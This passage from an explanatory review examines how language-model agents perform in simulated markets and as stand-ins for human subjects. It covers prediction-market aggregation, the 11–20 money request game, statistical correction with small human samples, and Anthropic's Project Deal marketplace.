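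The mixture of models also matters, but researchers can't yet predict how. Henning and colleagues saw one bubble in three mixed markets. Saxena and colleagues saw bubbles about half the time with a mixture of six models, and every time with five Qwen3-14B agents and one other model. Nobody has tested the same mixture on both tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the agents and how much from the rules.

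### Combining private clues into a price

In the asset markets, every agent had the same information. Real traders often know different things, and a good market price combines what they know. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether AI agents' trading produces such a price in a prediction market, where a share pays 1 if the answer to a question is Yes and 0 if it is No. The question was whether a company's profit would exceed a target, and the answer depended on three clues, each equally likely to be Yes or No.

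Three agents took turns to trade with a program that always bought and sold, so no agent had to wait for a partner. If agents hold q shares that pay on Yes and r shares that pay on No, the price of Yes is

e^(q/100) / (e^(q/100) + e^(r/100))

A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p earns 100 × ln(p/p₀) if the answer is Yes and 100 × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it is No. For example, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.75 earns about £41 or loses about £69. A trader who believes that Yes has probability b maximizes its expected profit where b/p = (1 − b)/(1 − p), which means p = b. A trader who thinks only about the current round should therefore move the price to the probability it believes, and the others can read its belief from the price.

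In the easy version, the share pays if at least two of the three clues are Yes, and in fact all three are. The first trader sees only its own clue, which is Yes. The share will then pay if at least one of the other two clues is Yes, which has a probability of 75%, so the trader sets the price at 0.75. If its clue had been No, it would have set the price at 0.25. The second trader can therefore infer from the price that the first clue was Yes. Its own clue is also Yes, so it moves the price to 1.

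The hardest version is based on a well-known logic puzzle. Each of the three traders has a clue that only the other two can see, and the share pays if exactly two clues are Yes. All three are Yes, so the share is worthless. The first trader sees two Yeses and sets the price at 0.5, because the payoff depends on its own clue. The others can now infer that at least one of the second and third clues is Yes, since the first trader would otherwise have set the price at 0. The second trader also sees two Yeses and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third clue had been No, the second trader would have known that its own was Yes and moved the price to 0 or 1. Because the price did not move, the third trader can conclude that its own clue is Yes and should set the price at 0.

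| | The share pays if | True clues | Correct prices after each trade | Median probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

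These results come from 1,772 markets that Galanis ran in January 2026 with eight models, from the small open model Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. According to the theory, fully rational traders should find the right answer in all four versions. The agents did worse as the required inference became longer, and in the hardest version the median price was no more accurate than a coin flip.

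The medium version is a weak test of inference, however, because its third trader always trades last and sees a No, which settles the answer. The final price can be right even if no trader learns from the others. Yet the average squared error was still about 0.2, close to the 0.25 that a market would get by staying at 0.5, so in a minority of markets the last trader must have failed to act properly on its own clue.

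Many such failures don't show up in the medians. Across all four versions, the average squared error was 0.266, slightly worse than if the price had never moved from 0.5. More than 19% of markets in the hardest version ended with a price near certainty on the wrong answer, compared with as few as 1.4% in the easy version. Teams of models that scored higher on a general index of test scores had fewer markets end this way, but their typical market was not significantly better.

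Several changes might have helped but made no significant difference on average. Galanis let agents post public comments, gave them more rounds, and told some to plan beyond the current round. In a later wave of 1,728 markets, he also told agents what had worked in the first wave. The theory predicts no effect from comments, extra rounds or planning, and Galanis counts those results as support for it. But it predicts no effect because the market should always find the answer. In the hardest version the market usually failed, so the theory can't explain why those changes had no effect there.

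The agents could have solved every version by truthfully announcing their clues, but their public comments were shorter than their private notes and usually revealed less. They became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, and did so in rounds 3 and 6 even when the market was going to last nine rounds. They were therefore probably imitating the end of a game rather than following a sensible plan to share information once it had lost its value.

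In April 2026, Galanis repeated the experiment in 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models available at the time but have since been replaced by newer ones. They found the answer more often than older models in the three easier versions, but not in the hardest one. There, many markets ended with a price near 0.5, where older models would have pushed it close to the wrong answer. The newer models still failed to combine the clues in these markets, but a price near 0.5 misleads people who rely on it much less.

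GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the two models that did worst in Smith's double auction. In the prediction market, a program accepts every trade at a known price, so an agent gains nothing by waiting for a partner to give in. Their better results there suggest that their trouble in the double auction had more to do with deciding when to accept a price than with inferring information from prices. A direct test would give the same agents private clues in a double auction and compare the final prices with those in Galanis's market.

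## Comparisons with human subjects and with real transactions

A result from a simulated market has external validity if it also holds outside the simulation. For language-model agents, this can mean that the simulation predicts what people would do or that it predicts what agents will do for real users. If an agent is more rational than people, as GPT-5-mini was in the second-price auctions, its behavior does not predict what people would do, but it may still predict what agents will do for real users.

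A researcher who uses a model in place of people to predict human behavior has to check its answers against human data. To predict how deployed agents will behave, researchers can test the same program that users will run, so only the setting differs. In real use, the agent follows its user's own instructions, trades goods without assigned values, and meets counterparties that an experimenter hasn't chosen.

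### The 11–20 money request game

In 2012, the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published a game that measures how many steps ahead a player thinks. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20. Someone who doesn't think about the opponent can request 20, the largest guaranteed amount. Someone who expects the opponent to request 20 should request 19 and collect 39. Someone who expects 19 should request 18, and so on.

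In equilibrium, players choose at random, because with any pair of fixed requests one player could gain by changing theirs. The probabilities they use make every request from 15 to 20 worth 20 on average. A request of k must therefore win the bonus with probability (20 − k)/20, which is the probability that the opponent requests k + 1. Players thus request 20 with a probability of 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each.

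In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) ran the game on eight models between February and April 2024, with 1,000 separate sessions per model. They compared the models' answers with those of the 108 people in the original experiment. The people typically requested 17, three steps below 20, while most of the models requested 19 or 20. The table shows four of the models, which the researchers retested in October, and a version of GPT-4o that they trained on human answers.

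| | Average request, April 2024 | Standard deviation, April 2024 | Average request, October 2024 | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19.00 | 0.00 | 19.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.51 | 2.57 | 15.65 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19.01 | 0.09 | 19.06 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.99 | 0.09 | 19.03 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, trained on human answers | 17.42 | 1.45 | 17.90 | 0.01 |

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.693 for distributions with no answer in common. GPT-4 requested 19 in every session, and its distance of 0.50 implies that only about 12% of people did. GPT-4's choice is not an equilibrium, because two copies of it would receive 19 each, when either could have received 20 for certain by requesting 20, or 38 by requesting 18.

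GPT-3.5's requests varied more than people's did, but some of that variation came from mistakes about the payoffs. Its explanations for requesting 12, 15 or 16 often included the false claim that this number offered the highest possible payoff.

Gao and colleagues tried several ways of making the models behave more like people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help in most cases, and neither did giving the models the age, income and other details of 143 further participants. When the prompt included three sample answers, the models mostly copied them. Access to the original paper reduced GPT-4's distance from the human results to 0.13, still a significant difference.

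Only the specially trained GPT-4o gave answers that a statistical test could not distinguish from human ones. But the researchers had built its training data to match the same 108 choices, so the test shows that the model can reproduce those data, not that it can predict new ones. Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, still had a distance of 0.20.

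### Right effects with the wrong spread

The 11–20 game is a single, rather abstract task. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) covers nine experiments from operations management, which studies decisions about stock, supply contracts, forecasts and queues. The human data came from a 2023 project in which several research groups repeated influential experiments from the journal *Management Science*. The 11 models tested included GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. All are now old, and none is a reasoning model.

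Zhang and colleagues counted an experiment as reproduced only if the model's data supported all the experiment's hypotheses at the 1% significance level. The two largest Qwen models reproduced seven of the nine experiments, GPT-4 reproduced six, and the smallest Llama model reproduced one. Across all models, 54 of 99 attempts succeeded. The researchers say the best models replicated nearly all the experiments, which is a generous description of six or seven out of nine.

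Some of the hypotheses are also easy to satisfy. In a forecasting experiment, participants predicted demand from past figures. The number α is roughly the share of the latest forecasting error that they built into the next forecast. Its best value is 0 when demand is stable and 0.94 when it is unstable. People overreacted in the stable setting, with an α of 0.59, and underreacted slightly in the unstable one, with 0.89. All 11 models erred in the same directions, but a program that used 0.5 in both settings would too. GPT-4's values were 0.16 and 0.33, so it underreacted far more than people did when demand was unstable.

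The models did worse when they had to interpret other participants' choices. In an experiment about queues, four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and each purchase lengthens the wait. If some consumers know the product's quality, a long wait suggests that it is good and a short wait suggests that it is bad. GPT-4 responded to short waits: as an uninformed consumer facing the shortest wait, it bought 100% of the time when nobody was informed and 12% of the time when others might be. DeepSeek-V3 responded to long waits, with purchases at a three-week wait rising from 0.7% to 89% under the same change, but no model reproduced both effects.

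Weaker models also made it harder to test the other agents. Informed consumers run by the smallest Llama model made the correct choice only 39% of the time, so other agents could learn little about quality from their purchases. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend checking each role separately before interpreting a market's overall result.

Even when a model reproduced an effect, its answers usually clustered around fewer values than people's. Zhang and colleagues compared the two distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For Llama-3.3-70B, differences in spread accounted for more than 70% of this distance in four of the nine experiments.

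A simulation with the right average but too little spread can badly mislead a seller. Suppose the most that real customers will pay for a product is spread evenly between $5 and $15. Raising the price from $9 to $11 reduces the share who buy from 60% to 40%. If every simulated customer has a limit of exactly $10, the average is correct, but the same price rise reduces the share who buy from 100% to zero.

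### Direction against size

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, April 2026) compared three models with 522 people on a non-economic task. Participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and 244 of them also saw a label with an AI system's assessment of each headline. For every human rating, each model received the headline, any label and a description of the person.

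| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 (9B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating gap between own side's headlines and the other side's | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Share of variation explained by the labels (partial η²) | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| Correlation with people's reactions, by headline, label and party | | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The labels affected all three models' ratings in a pattern that resembled the human one, but the size of the effect differed greatly between models. GPT-5.2's results were close to people's on every measure, while the labels explained 56 times as much of the variation in Llama's ratings as in people's.

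That last figure probably exaggerates the difference, because partial η² depends on how much the ratings vary for other reasons. If a label shifts two groups' ratings by the same number of points, partial η² will be higher for the group whose ratings otherwise vary less. Hoq and Weninger set the temperature to 0, which removes one source of variation. Comparing the shifts in rating points would distinguish an excessive reaction to the label from low variation in the ratings.

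### When model answers can replace human ones

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains two conditions that together justify using model answers in place of human data without correction. Both come from an econometric framework by Ludwig and colleagues (2025).

The first condition is that the model's training text contains no experiments of the kind the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Otherwise, the model's accuracy on known experiments could overstate its accuracy on new ones. Providers of the largest commercial models rarely publish their training data, so researchers may have to use models whose training data is public or study situations that arose after training ended.

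The second condition is that replacing human answers with model answers does not change the averages that define the quantity of interest. A model with a small prediction error can still fail this condition. Suppose that 40% of people buy a product at $10 and 30% buy it at $12, while a model predicts 45% and 25%. The model gets the average across the two prices right, but it predicts that the price rise reduces purchases by 20 percentage points instead of 10.

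Let Z be the condition whose effect the researcher wants to estimate, such as a higher price, and let ε be the model's answer minus the human one. In a simple regression of the model's answers on Z, the estimated effect is off by Cov(Z, ε)/Var(Z), so it is correct only if the model's errors are uncorrelated with the condition. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, but the estimated effect was off by about 30% and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

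A researcher can't verify this condition without human answers, and anyone who already had enough of them to be confident wouldn't need the model.

### Correcting the estimate with a small human sample

A more practical approach is to collect some human answers and use them to correct the model's. One method, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

human average − λ × (model average for the people in the sample − model average for a much larger group)

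Suppose a firm asks 100 people what they would pay for a product, and their answers average $6.00. A model predicts an average of $7.00 for the same people and $7.40 for 10,000 other profiles from the same population. With λ = 1, the estimate is 6.00 − (7.00 − 7.40) = $6.40. The model's tendency to overpredict affects both of its averages and cancels out, leaving the $0.40 by which it predicts the 100 people would pay less than the wider population. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and the method picks the value of λ that makes the estimate most precise.

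The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the model's predictions and people's answers. If model answers are practically unlimited, the best λ multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², so n people provide as much information as n/(1 − ρ²) would without the model. A correlation of 0.7 roughly doubles the effective sample size, but one of 0.35 increases it by only about 14%.

Real gains have been close to the lower figure. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones. The predictions raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, which is equivalent to adding 1,275 human decisions. In two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

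Companies would like to go further and predict the effect of a change they have not yet tested on anyone. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, study how a company could do this by using earlier human experiments to learn how people's responses relate to a model's predictions. The method assumes that, once the company knows the model's prediction and the person's characteristics, knowing which version the person saw does not help predict their response. It also assumes that the relationship between predictions and human responses is the same in the new experiment as in the old ones.

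Persson and colleagues at Spotify applied their method to the Upworthy Research Archive. The model's raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect on people, and a flexible correction closed the gap. Other comparisons have found that models exaggerate effects, so no single correction factor will work everywhere. The researchers warn that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful, and that firms still need human data to verify results for new interventions.

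### Memorised experiments

A model may reproduce the results of a famous experiment because they were in its training data. Gao and colleagues tested this by asking each model 100 times to state the rules of two games, the 11–20 game and one in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The models stated the guessing game's rules correctly 75% to 100% of the time, but almost never did so for the 11–20 game. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the guessing game, but some of their performance in those studies may have been recall.

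A model that can't recite the rules may still have seen the results. A stronger test is to change the payoffs so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. If the bonus in the 11–20 game were 1 shekel instead of 20, no request could earn more than 20 shekels. A model that still requested 17 would be imitating the published result rather than responding to the new payoffs.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by limiting their claims. Hullman and colleagues describe a design by Manning and Horton (2025), who defined a large family of games and drew from it at random, using one set to find the best prompts and another to measure accuracy. The result holds for that family even if the model has memorised some of its games, but not for games outside it. Such precautions are uncommon. A review of 53 comparisons between models and people found only one that checked models' predictions against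 human predictions on new scenarios.

### Too little variety

Averages don't show whether answers lack variety, so the test has to compare whole distributions. Because two groups of people never give identical answers, Zhang and colleagues used the distance between human groups at different research sites as a realistic benchmark.

Some popular tests give higher scores to models whose answers vary less. In one version of the Turing test, a model's answer beats a human's if people give the model's answer more often. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. One random person's answer beats another's with a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. A model that always chooses A wins 40% of the time, so it scores higher than a random person would.

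*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), a separate paper from *Machine Spirits*, reports both kinds of measure. It compares eight language models with ten "decision models", which return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. One task used a survey that asked American households how an unexpected 10% change in future earnings would affect their spending. Six of the eight language models were further from the human distribution than a rule that gives the seven possible answers equal probability.

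Another task used a field experiment in which job applicants chose between a standard position and one with a different arrangement, such as the option to work from home. As the difference in pay grew, the share of people who chose the better-paid job rose gradually, whereas the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. An employer who relied on the models would expect almost nobody to leave until the pay gap reached a certain point, and almost everybody to leave after that.

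### Sensitivity to wording

GPT-4 requested 19 in every English session of the 11–20 game but almost always 20 in Chinese. GPT-3.5's average request was 15.5 in English, 17.5 in Chinese and 18.1 in German. Researchers who each tested only one of these languages would reach different conclusions about how deeply the models reason. To avoid this, researchers can choose a set of paraphrases and languages before seeing any results, and report the results for all of them.

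Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) argue in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* that a simulation can serve as a source of hypotheses only if, at a minimum, the pattern it produces persists across new random seeds, paraphrased prompts and a change of model, and real data could contradict it. They think current methods do not support precise numerical forecasts from unconstrained language models.

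Stability alone does not show that a model behaves like people, because people do react to some changes. A useful test therefore includes both a change that affects people's choices and one that does not. Gao and colleagues tested two variants of their game. In the first, a request of 20 also wins the bonus if the opponent requests 11, and people chose 19 more often than in the original. In the second, every number below 20 pays 17 before any bonus, and people's choices hardly changed. GPT-4 requested 19 in all three versions, so it matched people's stability in the second variant only because it reacted to neither change.

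### The case for simulated subjects

Few defenders of simulated subjects want to abolish human experiments, so they can accept most of these findings. Saxena and colleagues point out that many economic models assume people have full information and optimise perfectly. Considerable evidence contradicts that assumption, so an imperfect language model may still be an improvement.

Models are also better at qualitative predictions than their poor distributions suggest. Hullman and colleagues cite two large collections of experiments in which simulated and human effect sizes correlated at roughly 0.5 and 0.85. In a 2024 study by Manning and colleagues, which included an auction and bargaining over a mug, simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two they got wrong were small. GPT-4o's roughly correct ranking of auction formats by how hard people find them is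 a similar success.

Cheap pilots are probably the most convincing use of these simulations. A simulation can reveal confusing instructions or help a researcher choose among a hundred possible designs before people take part in the real experiment. A wrong lead wastes one follow-up study.

How much a pilot helps depends on its rate of false alarms. According to Hullman and colleagues, Cui and colleagues (2025) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If 10 out of 100 hypotheses are true, a pilot that detects 81% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 20% of the others selects 26, of which 8 are true, so the success rate rises from 10% to 31%. If it wrongly confirms 83% of the others, it selects 83,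 of which 8 are true, so the success rate stays at about 10%. These rates may come from different models, and some of the original experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect, so the second case is pessimistic.

Decision models could make simulated subjects cheaper and more varied. In all three of Saxena and colleagues' tasks, the four leading decision models were closer to the human distribution than the language models were. They were about ten times faster than the fastest language model and could be over a hundred times cheaper. However, the language models matched people's most common answers in the games better.

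### Real goods and real owners

Project Deal addresses the second question, because its agents worked for real people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The interviews took less than ten minutes. Each participant had a budget of $100. For a week, the agents advertised and bargained on the company's chat system without consulting the participants.

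Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned which version counted only after completing a survey. The version that counted was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The owners then met to exchange the goods.

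The next table gives the estimated effect of having an Opus agent instead of a Haiku one.

| | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per participant | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

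The stronger agent was worth about 13% of the average price of $20.05 to a seller and 12% to a buyer. In the simulated negotiations of Zhu, Sun and colleagues, weaker sellers lost a similar share, but weaker buyers lost much less. This suggests that simulated results carry over better for sellers than for buyers, but it is only a rough check because the models and goods were different.

These price differences come from deals that nobody carried out, because the market whose deals were honored contained no Haiku agents. The agents still had real owners' instructions and real goods to sell, and the participants didn't know which market was real. Anthropic also cautions that the agents chose their trading partners, so if Opus agents found better opportunities, the estimates might overstate the price effect.

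Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals by Opus and Haiku agents almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this sample is too small to rule out that many people noticed. Even if 70% of all users preferred their Opus results, a test with 28 people would detect this only about half the time.

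The participants in Project Deal were volunteers from one AI company who traded inexpensive belongings with colleagues. Every agent was a version of Claude, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Agents that deal with strangers or professional sellers may face manipulation that Project Deal did not test.

The experiment also shows that agents can misjudge what an item is worth to their owners. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. An agent in a laboratory market with assigned reservation prices can't make this mistake, because the experimenter tells it what each item is worth. But nobody knows what each of the more than 500 items listed in this experiment was worth to each participant, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the possible gain the agents achieved.

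### Users' instructions

People using the same model might still get different results if they give it different instructions, but in Project Deal, Anthropic found no significant advantage from asking for aggressive negotiation. Sellers who asked for it received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher, and the difference was not significant after accounting for this. Buyers who asked for it paid an estimated $0.56 more, which was also not significant.

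Anthropic infers that model quality mattered much more than the instructions, but the data don't establish this. The p-value for buyers, 0.778, implies a margin of error of almost $4, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did. Participants also chose their own instructions, so aggressive and friendly negotiators may have differed in other ways. Assigning the instructions at random would give a clearer answer.

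Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that users' demographics and prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform. If that holds generally, a simulation that gives every agent the same professionally written prompt will miss some of the inequality between users. People who are worse at explaining what they want could keep getting worse deals even after everyone has access to the best model.

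### How results age

An estimate from one of these experiments applies to a particular model at a particular time. When Gao and colleagues repeated the 11–20 game in October 2024, GPT-4 still requested 19 every time, but Claude 3 Sonnet had gone from almost always requesting 20 to almost always requesting 19, even though the researchers specified a dated version of the model. They describe the changes over time as small, although this one changed the model's usual answer, and they don't identify the cause. In simulated shops, products similarly gained or lost market share after a provider updated its model.

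Persson and colleagues' method for correcting results from models used as human surrogates assumes that the model, the prompt and the sampling settings stay fixed. A correction that works for one model may not work for its successor, so a firm that changes models has to collect new human data or show that the old relationship between model and human responses still holds.

Publishing a test can also make it less reliable. Gao and colleagues warn that their results could change once a model memorises the game or their paper. A later model might then request 17 more often and look more human without being any better at predicting people in a new game. Changing the payoffs or the story therefore becomes more important the longer a test has been public.

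Estimates of price differences between models go out of date fastest. Four months after the December interviews, Anthropic's report referred to Opus 4.5 as its "then-frontier model". The $2.68 that Opus sellers gained is the gap between two particular models, and it would disappear if everybody used the same one. Human data and experimental designs stay useful much longer. A firm that keeps the prompts, the market program and the human answers can repeat the experiment before each model update and see whether its agent still behaves the same way. Researchers who need others to be able to reproduce an exact result can use open models, because a downloaded copy doesn't change.
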